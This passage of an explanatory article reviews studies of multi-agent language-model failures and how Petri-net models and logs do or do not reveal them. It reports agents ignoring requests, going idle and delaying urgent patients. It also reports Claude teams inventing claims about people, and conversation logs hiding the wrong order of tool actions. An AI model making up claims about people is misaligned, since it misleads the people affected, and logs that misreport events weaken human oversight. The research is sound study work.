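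The repair is a guard on that transition. Paliskara and colleagues blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, then reran episodes that had failed. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the block, and Claude Sonnet 5 teams in 62%, compared with 30%. But even with the request in context, agents honored it only 56% to 68% of the time in the original runs.

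The other failures are harder to find with a net. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. A state space contains runs in which agents stay idle whichever language model they use, so it couldn't have predicted this drop. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. In the group orders, more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained invented claims about a person.

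Identical agents can also waste a resource by all making the same choice. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs were waiting, and option A had room for six and option B for two. After seeing a record of an earlier success, the agents all chose A in each of the 24 trials and completed six jobs instead of eight. A net would include this outcome among many others but would not show that it was the typical one.

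### What the logs leave out

These studies don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use, because Srinivasan and colleagues chose conflicting goals and Paliskara and colleagues chose resources that can't satisfy everyone. Deployed systems may rarely face such conflicts, or may face worse ones.

The labels are uncertain too. Language models assigned many of them, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check their models' judgments of consent and invented claims against human judgments. The categories don't always fit either, and one of three cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches no single MAST mode cleanly. Dantas and colleagues, who surveyed safety methods for language-model agents, give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

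A log can even show the wrong order of events. The agent framework LangGraph runs all the tool calls in one turn at the same time. Khan gave agents five tools for setting up a website that had to run in a fixed order: create the database, update its structure, load the data, build a search index and let in visitors. GPT-4o mini requested several tools at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the actions took effect in the wrong order. Some runs let in visitors before the database existed. The tools and their delays were simulated, but the framework and the model's requests were real. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time and never had the problem.

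The conversation log always listed results in the order of the requests, so someone reading it would have found nothing wrong. A net in which the five calls can finish in any order has only 32 markings, and the marking in which visitors arrive before the database exists is one firing from the initial marking.
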